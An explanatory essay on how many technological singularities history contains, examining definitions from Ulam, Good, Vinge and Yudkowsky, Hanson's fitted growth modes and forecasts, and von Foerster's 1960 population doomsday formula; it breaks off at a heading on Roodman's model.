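# Can a singularity happen more than once? How the count of history's turning points depends on the threshold

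## What people mean by a singularity, and what must be fixed before counting

In writing about technology and history, a singularity is a change after which even someone who knew the earlier trends well would be badly wrong about what came next. The word comes from mathematics and physics, and most people now use it for a future event, the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans. Some writers also apply it to past events, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

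The two uses give different counts. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that the next singularity would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), wrote of "the Singularity", a single event that he expected within about thirty years and thought would end the human era.

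Hanson and Vinge were describing much the same future. Hanson too thought that the next singularity would most likely come from machines able to do human mental work. They disagree about whether the arrival of farming and industry were events of the same kind. That disagreement is partly about history and partly only about words, and the two parts are hard to separate until the terms are defined.

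### Where the term came from

Discussions of the singularity usually start from *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. He does not mention intelligent machines, give a date, or suggest that the event would be the only one of its kind. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That suggests unpredictability more than infinity, though Ulam does not record whether von Neumann meant the phrase in this technical sense.

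The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea of a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion".

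Vinge joined the two ideas. By his own account, in an interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. As a novelist, he found that a realistic story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to understand its world.

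The wording of these early texts matters to the count. In 1983 Vinge wrote of "a kind of singularity". In 1993 he introduced "a singularity", then added the capital letter and the definite article "for the purposes of this paper", and that form became the common name. The same essay compares the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, which is a partial precedent. His later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), groups agriculture, fire and the printing press as "other inventions" and calls the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom perhaps the closest analogy. So the best-known believer in one Singularity recognised an earlier event of comparable size, but it came before farming, writing and everything else that historians study.

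Vinge also thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress carried to an extreme. But Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of a singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, emphasized steady acceleration instead, and LessWrong, a discussion site, records his date for the event as 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted the theories the term had come to cover into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He pointed out that the strong versions contradict each other. Extending today's curves of computer power to the year 2099 assumes that those trends will continue after superhuman minds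 arrive, which the other two schools deny.

### Four senses, and whether each can recur

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of the term. He noted that many writers combine several of them, and that there is confusion over whether the important thing is a sudden event, its uniqueness in history, the process behind it or the long trend. Most of the nine fall into four groups: a mathematical infinity, a limit on prediction, a switch to faster growth, and the arrival of minds greater than human. Whether a singularity can happen twice depends on which of these is meant.

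The SF Encyclopedia explains that a singularity in mathematics is a point where a graphed equation veers off toward infinity and stops giving meaningful results. In this literal sense there could be at most one singularity, because a quantity that had become infinite could not start growing again. Hardly anyone takes the word literally, though. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible, and in 2005 Vinge described a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

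On a weaker reading, the infinity shows that the formula fits only for a while. It must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity, and some other pattern then takes over. Sandberg defends this use by pointing to theories of gravity, whose equations contain singularities but work well away from them. This reading allows repetition. In one model from his survey, a city grows toward infinity, runs short of resources, and avoids collapse through an innovation that restarts the curve, with each cycle shorter than the one before.

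A limit on prediction, by contrast, depends on the observer. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the events beyond the Singularity as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". But every observer faces some such limit, and it moves forward as the observer does. *Superintelligence in the Upload* (2014), a blog post that uses von Neumann's wording as its test, concludes that singularities "are not new in human history". People in the nineteenth century could not have imagined the Internet or microsurgery, and people in the ninth could not have imagined the steam locomotive. The definition permits any number of repetitions, and the count depends on how far apart in time the observers are. Spacing them a thousand years apart gives one singularity per millennium, while spacing them a century apart gives ten.

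Critics of the whole idea go further. They argue that nobody can predict the stock market or most of the weather, so on this definition both are permanent singularities and the term doesn't distinguish anything special. But forecasters know a good deal about both. Next July's temperatures will fall within a familiar range, and share prices have long-run averages. Vinge meant that we would be unable to predict even the range of outcomes, including whether there will be people at all. I think most readers would accept that difference.

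The reply works, though, only by setting a minimum for how much of a forecast has to fail. Some past changes might still meet it. For example, few people in the 1440s can have included a society of mass literacy in the range of futures they expected.

The third sense, a switch to faster growth, is Hanson's. He defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and looks for it in growth rates. The economy doubles at a regular interval for a long time, then switches to a much shorter one. Such a switch can happen more than once, and two people with the same data can check each other's count. Sandberg called Hanson's model "unique in predicting multiple past singularities", but Sandberg's own survey includes another kind of transition that recurs, the metasystem transition, in which separate units join under a higher level of control. Biological examples include multicellular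 life, sexual reproduction and societies, but these transitions have no growth rate to measure.

Kurzweil's accelerating change fits awkwardly here. In its strong form, as Yudkowsky states it, technology follows smooth curves and forecasters can date inventions in advance. A trend that yields good dates is still a guide. Accelerating change does contradict the common expectation that the next fifty years will bring roughly as much change as the last fifty.

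In the fourth sense, a singularity is the first arrival of greater-than-human minds, which by definition can happen only once, but small changes of wording allow for more than one. If the test is the arrival of minds greater than any before them, the rise of humans passes, and a machine intelligence would be at least the second case. If the test is the feedback process, the number is open, because processes can stall and restart. The philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity this way in *The Singularity*, as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both of these and more chip production. If the software explosion levels off early, the other two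 remain possible.

Hanson had pressed Vinge to be more specific in a 1998 mailing-list exchange. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand. Hanson, in *Singularity*, complained that this seemed to mean only "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Neither of Vinge's points includes a growth rate or a speed. We therefore cannot use economic records to show that Vinge was wrong to speak of one event, or his essay to show that Hanson was wrong to count several.

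### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the evidence about past singularities consists of growth curves, and the count depends largely on the shape of the curve. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the quantity always takes the same time to double. This doubling time is about 70 divided by the annual percentage rate, which gives about 35 years at 2 percent and about 10 years at 7 percent.

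In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. Suppose a quantity starts at 100, growing at 1.25 percent a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The first doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, then 10, then 5. Infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years, so the formula goes to infinity in year 80. An exponential curve with the same first doubling reaches only 400 by then.

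| Year | Exponential, doubling every 40 years | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 200 | 200 |
| 60 | 283 | 400 |
| 70 | 336 | 800 |
| 75 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 400 | no finite value |

One equation covers both cases. Let the yearly increase in a quantity X be g times X^φ, where g is a constant. If φ equals 1, X grows exponentially and stays finite forever. If φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The table's hyperbola has φ equal to 2. A quantity now growing at 2 percent a year would become infinite in 50 years if φ is 2, 100 years if φ is 1.5 and 500 years if φ is 1.1. Some economists reject every value above 1 because they consider infinite knowledge impossible. Sandberg answers that a model can be accurate for a long time without holding forever, and that other factors can take over near the date.

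A logarithmic scale makes these shapes easier to tell apart. On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 400 to 800. An exponential curve on an ordinary axis looks flat and then seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is, and a reader may mistake the bend for a turning point. On a logarithmic axis the same curve is a straight line. A switch to a shorter doubling time appears as a kink, and hyperbolic growth appears as a line that keeps getting steeper. Plotting the time remaining on a logarithmic scale as well turns the hyperbola into a straight line, because the quantity doubles each time the remaining years halve. Kurzweil's best-known chart of milestones uses logarithmic scales on both axes.

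A single exponential therefore contains no singularity, however large the quantity grows, while a chain of exponentials contains one at each kink. A hyperbola goes to infinity at a single date and has no kinks before then, so someone who thinks growth has been hyperbolic can accept all the acceleration Hanson describes and still find no separate past events to count.

### The choices behind a count

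Anyone who counts singularities must first choose a variable, such as world product (the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year), population, computing power or intelligence. That choice alone can determine the result. Computing power per dollar rose enormously in the late twentieth century, yet Hanson found no acceleration in world product between 1950 and 2003 traceable to a particular technology. His own series also changes variables as it goes back in time, from world product to human population to brain size. Someone who regards humans as one successful animal species among many might deny that any of these quantities matters more than the number of dinosaurs once did.

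Counting singularities also requires a minimum size. Hanson counts only very large changes in the growth rate of the entire economy, which excludes fire, writing, computers and plastics. Vinge sets a higher minimum, which also excludes farming.

A definition also needs a minimum speed, and the count depends on whether speed is measured against the previous era or a human lifetime. Hanson compares each transition with the era before it, and finds that each took less time than the previous economy had needed to double. The transition to farming was fast by that measure, but it took a few thousand years, too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Even the transition to industry, which took a few centuries, was slow compared with a lifetime. Vinge's lecture describes a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours and a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose beginning and end people might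 still dispute. If a singularity had to fit within one lifetime, either kind of takeoff would count, but farming and industry, Hanson's two best historical cases, would not.

The count also depends on how much of the world a change must affect. Sandberg distinguishes local singularities, in which one small group pulls ahead of everyone else, from global ones, which carry the whole economy along. Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* leaves out local improvements that barely change the total. But every global change begins as a local one. The first farmers were a few of the roughly four million people then alive, so dating farming by its global effect puts it much later than dating it by its origin.

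Even under a single definition, the count depends on how far back one looks. In Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, the years since 1950 contain no singularity, the last 7,000 years contain one, and the last two million years contain two. Going back to the big bang adds perhaps two more, which he calls very speculative.

The minimum size, speed and breadth make up the threshold. A low threshold gives a liberal count, which includes many past events, and a high one gives a conservative count, which includes few or none. Both can be consistent, and neither is more scientific, as long as the person counting applies the same threshold to the past and to the future event in question. The count becomes inconsistent when someone includes farming under a low threshold and then expects the next case to be as drastic as Vinge's.

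Suppose an economy doubles every 1,000 years, later every 200 years, and later still every 20. Growth has sped up twice, first fivefold and then tenfold. A threshold of threefold gives two singularities, a threshold of eightfold gives one, and a threshold of twentyfold gives none. Now suppose the records of the middle period are missing. We would see only one fiftyfold jump, and the count would be one under all three thresholds.

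## Counting by growth rate: two to four past singularities

Hanson bases his count on curves fitted to an estimate of world product that goes back two million years. He calls each long period of steady doubling a growth mode. He announced the idea in June 1998 and revised the paper for more than two years, so the numbers differ slightly between versions. The 3 May 2000 revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) gives both fitted models in full, and a substantially newer version followed that October.

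### The data behind the curves

Brad DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, built the world product series in 1998 by multiplying population by income per head. He took population from the economist Michael Kremer, who put it at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 720 million in 1750. He used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for income from 1820 on. He had almost no data on earlier income, and wrote in an account reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014) that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air".

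Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when people were richer, and each extra percentage point of annual growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. DeLong used this relation to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. Population grew by only about 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. Skeletal evidence supports this conclusion, since preindustrial men averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today.

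Before 1820, the series is mostly population history in other units. Most long-run population estimates agree, but DeLong mentions one for about 5000 BC, almost exactly when Hanson's farming mode takes over, that is eight times the others. DeLong also multiplied output per head since 1800 by four to account for new kinds of goods. He called the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without it. Hanson used the adjusted series.

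Hanson changed only DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from a single 1960 article. He replaced them with two newer estimates, drawn partly from genetics, of about 10,000 people around two million BC and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. That left 54 data points in the whole series.

The growth estimate for the whole hunting era depends on those two points. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million implies a doubling about every 220,000 years, and growth from there to 4 million implies one about every 250,000. The two rates match well, but two intervals cannot show whether growth was steady within them. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

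### Three modes or four

Hanson first modelled world product as a sum of exponential curves, one for each growth mode. The fastest curve starts out negligible and eventually outgrows the rest. He chose the starting levels and doubling times that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. Using logarithms gives a 10 percent error the same weight in 5000 BC as in 1990. With the raw figures, the last few decades would dominate the fit.

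A sum of three exponential curves fitted visibly badly, but adding a fourth gave a good fit, with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single hyperbola (later authors have fitted hyperbolic curves with more careful statistics). However, one of the four curves, which doubled every 58 years and was the largest term only from 1730 to 1903, made little historical sense. Hanson suspected that it only smoothed the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt.

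So he tried a second way of combining the curves, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use for two inputs that may compete or support each other. For an old sector of size x and a new one of size y, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If the power a equals 1, total output is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, until the total follows whichever sector is bigger. The switch becomes more gradual as a falls toward 0.

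This is because total growth is a weighted average of the two sectors' growth rates, with weights x^a and y^a. If the new sector is one hundredth the size of the old, its growth rate gets about 1 percent of the weight in an ordinary sum. It gets almost none when a is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the switch to farming, but 39 percent when a is 0.094, his estimate for the switch to industry. Even a tiny industrial sector therefore raises the growth of the whole economy. Hanson finds this plausible because farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farms.

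The 58-year mode disappears because the CES formula already includes a 58-year doubling time as a point in the fall from 909 years to 6.3, so no separate mode is needed. With the fitted values, the formula gives a doubling time of about 62 years in 1800, 27 years in 1900 and 14 years in 2000.

| Mode (May 2000 revision) | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES combination | Largest term from |
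|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two models have the same number of adjustable values, and the CES version's total squared error is only 8.5 percent smaller, a thin margin for choosing between three modes and four. Hanson preferred the CES version, in which, oddly, industry does not become the larger sector until 2020 and the world has never yet grown at the pure industrial rate. The March 2000 draft gave the date as 2019, and Hanson (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes a reader, Hal Finney, who at first took it for a typing error. Hanson kept the idea, and Treder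 (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes a passage in which the industrial transition "is not over yet" and the economy is still approaching a doubling time of about six years.

### From doubling times to a count

The count for either model is the number of steps that reach the threshold, where a step is one mode's doubling time divided by the next one's. In the sum of exponentials, the steps are about 148 (brains to hunting), 267 (hunting to farming), 15 (farming to the unnamed mode) and 4 (the unnamed mode to industry). In the CES combination, which goes straight from farming to industry, they are about 152, 246 and 144.

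| Smallest fall in doubling time that counts | Sum | CES | Sum, without brains | CES, without brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300-fold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Farming is the most secure entry, since it passes every threshold up to 246 in both models. Whether the Industrial Revolution counts depends on the model. At a threshold of 100, the sum of exponentials excludes it, because the fit splits it into steps of 15 and 4, which combine to only 57. The CES combination includes it, but only because it gives industry a 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Dividing 909 years by those 19 gives a step of 48. Based on growth that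 has already happened, a conservative count at 100 therefore includes farming but not industry.

A threshold of 3 has the opposite fault, because fluctuations within a single growth mode can nearly reach it. Kremer's population figures imply a doubling time of about 570 years in the last millennium BC, 1,560 years in the first millennium AD and 730 years between 1000 and 1500. The growth rate fell nearly threefold and then doubled within what Hanson treats as one steady mode. He acknowledges such swings and attributes most of his model's error to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years. The fourfold increase from the unnamed mode to industry is not much larger than these swings. A threshold of 10 is above them, and at 10 the two models agree.

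The step from brains to hunting is doubtful for a different reason. It divides a doubling time for brains by a doubling time for world product, and its size depends on which feature of animals one picks. Hanson used fossil evidence that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million, which together imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. Using relative brain size instead would give a step of about 217 in the first model, and using body mass would give one of about 304, enough to pass even the highest threshold in the table.

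Hanson claims that every mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. This depends on counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, though he concedes that brain growth is "not obviously a growth in world product". In an abstract posted in April 2000, he made the claim on the condition "if we count" animal brains. Without them, the pattern has two steps.

In a comment on a blog post by Hanson, one reader proposed, by contrast, keeping only the evolution of humans, arguing that it replaced the exchange of DNA with the exchange of thoughts in words. This also gives a count of one, but the event is different.

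Hanson's 2008 article goes back further, to an era when the universe itself kept doubling, lasting from shortly after the big bang to the first animals. That makes five eras with four switches between them, so he calls the next switch "perhaps the fifth." The article gives no doubling time for the universe, so readers cannot check the first switch against any threshold.

### Why Hanson leaves out fire, writing and computers

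Hanson's argument for excluding famous inventions starts from diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a large improvement in one usually improves the tractor only slightly. The same is true of an industry, and more so of the world economy, which has more parts than any other system people have made. Many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all slow down as the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match it.

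The record on computers supports him. Growth did not speed up, even though the computers on an ordinary desk now have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, as the economist Charles Jones notes in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

There is no comparable record for fire. People learned to control it somewhere in the long gap between Hanson's prehistoric data points, and a burst of growth lasting 50,000 years could fall within that gap without appearing in his data. The genetic study behind his figures found only that it "cannot reject exponential growth" in the period, which does not show that growth was smooth. Writing appeared in the early farming era, for which Hanson also considers the data poor. He may be right about both fire and writing, but we cannot confirm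 it from his growth data.

### Where new modes come from

In an essay for the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall objected that the curves describe the switches between growth modes without explaining them. The modes, he wrote, "don't descend from above" but arise from feedback loops within the economy. Farming let people live in towns, which meant buildings, food storage and more trade. In industry, machines made machines. The speed of the next mode should depend on how fast minds can make other minds, and Hall saw no reason for it to match the earlier jumps.

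Hall also disliked that if the jumps stay the same size, a chain of ordinary exponentials reaches a mathematical infinity in a finite time. Suppose that every mode lasts nine doublings and grows 100 times faster than the last. If the doubling time starts at 15 years, the first mode lasts 135 years, the next 16 months and the one after that 5 days. Infinitely many modes fit into less than 137 years. Roodman makes the same point about Hanson's approach.

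Hall addressed this by letting the jumps shrink. If the factors of 250 for farming and 60 for industry begin a declining series, the next factor is about 15, and the economy would double every year. If the series continued strictly, the factor would soon drop below 1, meaning growth would slow, so Hall preferred a curve that levels off at 1. Two data points are too few to choose between his pattern and Hanson's.

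Hanson had already suggested two possible mechanisms inside the economy. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may make more attempts at finding one. Either would explain why a switch comes after a certain amount of growth, but not how much faster the new mode will be, so Hall's main doubt stands. Hanson also thought an endless series of modes was unreasonable and expected physical limits to prevent one.

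Taken literally, the first model shows why a mechanism is needed. Roodman observes that a sum of exponentials implies that every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to notice. Suppose farming had always doubled every 860 years and matched hunting in 4700 BC, when hunting supported about 4 million people. Before about 24,000 BC, it would then have fed less than one person. The farming curve can therefore describe how farming overtook hunting, but not how farming began. According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes, nobody has a good account of what was special about the two periods in which growth jumped.

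Both men looked for early signs of a new mode in activities already growing as fast as the economy would grow in that mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took roughly a century to double. Hanson took this as weak evidence that organised science drives the industrial mode. Hall treated it as a precedent and gave computers, which improve on a cycle of about a year, the role that journals had played. He called the inference "a shot in the dark". It is no stronger than that, because Hanson also lists important discoveries as doubling every 20 years and American engineers every 10, and nobody in 1750 could have known which series to watch.

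### Forecasts of the next mode, and how they have fared

Hanson forecasts the next switch by assuming that two quantities follow the same distributions at every switch: how much growth speeds up and how much the economy grows beforehand. He can then treat past values as samples of the next one. In the CES combination, dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speedups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he calculates when the economy will have doubled as many times under industry as it did under an earlier mode.

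| Source | When the next mode arrives | Its doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998 announcement | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| Hanson, May 2000, sum | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | about 18 days to 4 years |
| Hanson, May 2000, CES | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Hanson, 2008 | around 2075 | a week to a month |

The first row comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998). *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), from the same month, instead uses the supply and demand for investment capital and reaches a later date, roughly a century and a half away. A variant in the May 2000 paper counts only the new sector's own doublings, which moves the CES dates to 2067, 2075 or 2120.

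The 2008 article's doubling times of a week to a month do not follow from the numbers printed beside them. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. Starting from six years, the CES model's unobserved industrial doubling time, gives roughly a week to a month. Hanson's more recent wording, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is closer to the result from 15 years. It describes a transition lasting about a decade, "sometime in the next few centuries", to an economy that doubles every few months or faster. Hanson also thought the 2008 article opened "a bit too boldly". It announced a change more dramatic than farming or industry, whereas his last draft had said that the change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

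The sample is tiny. If Hanson is right that all the steps come from one distribution, the chance that the next step falls within the range of the earlier ones is only one in three with two earlier steps, and one in two with three. The CES model's narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is therefore far less exact than it looks. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any pattern, but finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

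*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* goes further and asks what rule of inference permits the extrapolation. Nobody would use growth modes to predict the effects of a nuclear bomb on New York, and knowing that they don't apply requires a causal account of the event. (Yudkowsky likewise rejects farming and industry as guides to machine intelligence.) Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates. That is a fair reply to someone who proposes a different estimate, but it does not make Hanson's own range any more reliable.

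Hanson ran one test himself, refitting both models with data only up to 1900 and forecasting growth to 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise in world product, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, his favourite, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. The first result is impressive, but about half of the 37-fold rise depends on DeLong's fourfold adjustment for new goods, which DeLong considered somewhat arbitrary. Spread evenly over two centuries, that adjustment accounts for a factor of two in the twentieth century.

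That test concerned growth within the industrial era. A harder test is to imagine someone in 1700 using Hanson's method to forecast industry. They would have been right that a much faster mode of growth was possible. But the earlier transitions, which sped up growth about 150-fold and 250-fold, would have suggested a new doubling time of four to six years. The actual doubling time was 15 to 19 years, so the forecast would have overstated the speed about fourfold. It would also have put industry's arrival some nine centuries late, because farming would have dominated until roughly AD 2800 if it had lasted through as many doublings as hunting.

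No new growth mode has appeared in world product as of late 2026. This is weak evidence against the models, since three of the sample dates had passed before Hanson published them and the earliest of the others is 2032. The models also imply a present growth rate, which can be compared with the data. For 2000 to 2019, the CES formula gives a doubling time of about 13 years and the sum of exponentials gives about 15. The actual figure was 19, or about 16 with a continued allowance for new goods, so the sum is close and the CES formula is too fast. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's series without the new-goods adjustment, finds that the acceleration of growth has reversed over the last 50 years, whereas the CES model has it continuing toward a doubling every six years.

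The slower pace also pushes back the best-known date for the next growth mode. In 2008 Hanson counted ten industrial doublings and expected the next mode at the sixteenth, around 2075, which implies a doubling about every 11 years. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, the sixteenth would come around 2120.

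## Does the record show separate jumps or one long acceleration?

Hanson's count assumes that the growth rate held steady for long periods and then jumped. On that view, there have been several singularities, and the timing of the next one depends on whatever causes the jumps. Other writers see one continuous acceleration in much the same estimates, with growth speeding up as the world's population and economy got larger. If they are right, farming and industry are parts of a single curve, and there are no separate singularities to count before the date when it reaches infinity.

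### The population formula of 1960

The best-known formula of this kind describes population. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger human population might instead cope better with its environment and grow faster, because people can communicate and therefore cooperate.

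They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the population and T is the number of years left until a fixed date. The fit also supplies the date, which came out as 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve.

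Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The three authors argued that the pattern was old and stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population figures of their own day. But the early figures are guesses, and other scholars have guessed differently. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while Kremer's series, on which Hanson's curves are based, gives 170 million. For 10,000 BC, the formula gives about 16 million, four times Kremer's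 figure.

The date is also less certain than the margin suggests. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve by eye, a date of about 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The published margin reflects only the scatter of the 24 estimates around the best curve, not any errors the estimates share.

### What population did instead

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the article appeared, and the birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level. Yet the formula kept giving good estimates for another thirty years. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. After that the two diverged quickly. The formula gives more than 25 billion people for 2020, but the actual population only recently passed 8 billion.

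The formula kept fitting the population total after growth stopped accelerating because a total responds slowly to a change in its growth rate. The growth rate in the formula rises from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3 percent in 1994. Actual growth reached about 2 percent in the 1960s, faster than the formula required at the time, so the population moved ahead of the formula's total. Growth then slowed, but it took decades for the formula's total to catch up. Anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the end of the acceleration about thirty years late.

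The article caused a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world, as MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. Demographers objected that the doubling time cannot fall below the nine months of a pregnancy, among other things, according to a retrospective Science news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Dorn was wrong about that, and Umpleby's list of follow-up articles at George Washington University includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

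When the date arrived, commentators disagreed about how seriously von Foerster had meant his prediction. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in Science in October 2026, called its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that von Foerster's article was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, and thought its real point was that societies regulate themselves, so past data cannot predict them. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) supports the claim that the article was tongue-in-cheek, since it reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population.

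The choice of day was certainly a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but not of von Foerster's article, which ends by calling for a way to cut the birth rate by about half. The birth rate did fall by about that much, though nobody built the central control mechanism (a "peoplo-stat") that he and his coauthors had in mind.

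Von Foerster's curve fitted nineteen centuries of population estimates and then stopped fitting. A 1960 forecast based on it would have been wrong about the population of 2020 by a factor of three. By the definition in the first section, the end of accelerating population growth is therefore a candidate for a singularity. Hanson doesn't count it because he looks only for changes to faster growth.

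### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster gave only a loose reason why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer gave a more exact one in 1993, based on two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of producing a useful idea, which everyone can then use, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The second is that, before modern times, better technology increased the population instead of making people richer.

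Suppose output is A × N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Output per person is then A × N^(α−1). If population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence level, N must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is 2/3, population grows three times as fast as technology. Since technology grows at a rate proportional to N, population does too, which explains the hyperbola of 1960.

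In this explanation, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The last step stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. Ideas can still raise output, but the extra output no longer leads to more people to come up with ideas.

Kremer tested his theory by comparing population growth rates with population size, and found them roughly proportional. He also checked whether the model's errors are independent of each other, which most writers on the subject ignore. Roodman explained in a 2020 discussion that if the errors can take any form, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline fits the data, because the errors absorb whatever the curve misses. A wrong curve is usually recognizable because it misses in the same direction many times in a row. For example, a curve that levels off in 1950 will be too low in every later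 decade if population keeps rising.

### Roodman's model and its date

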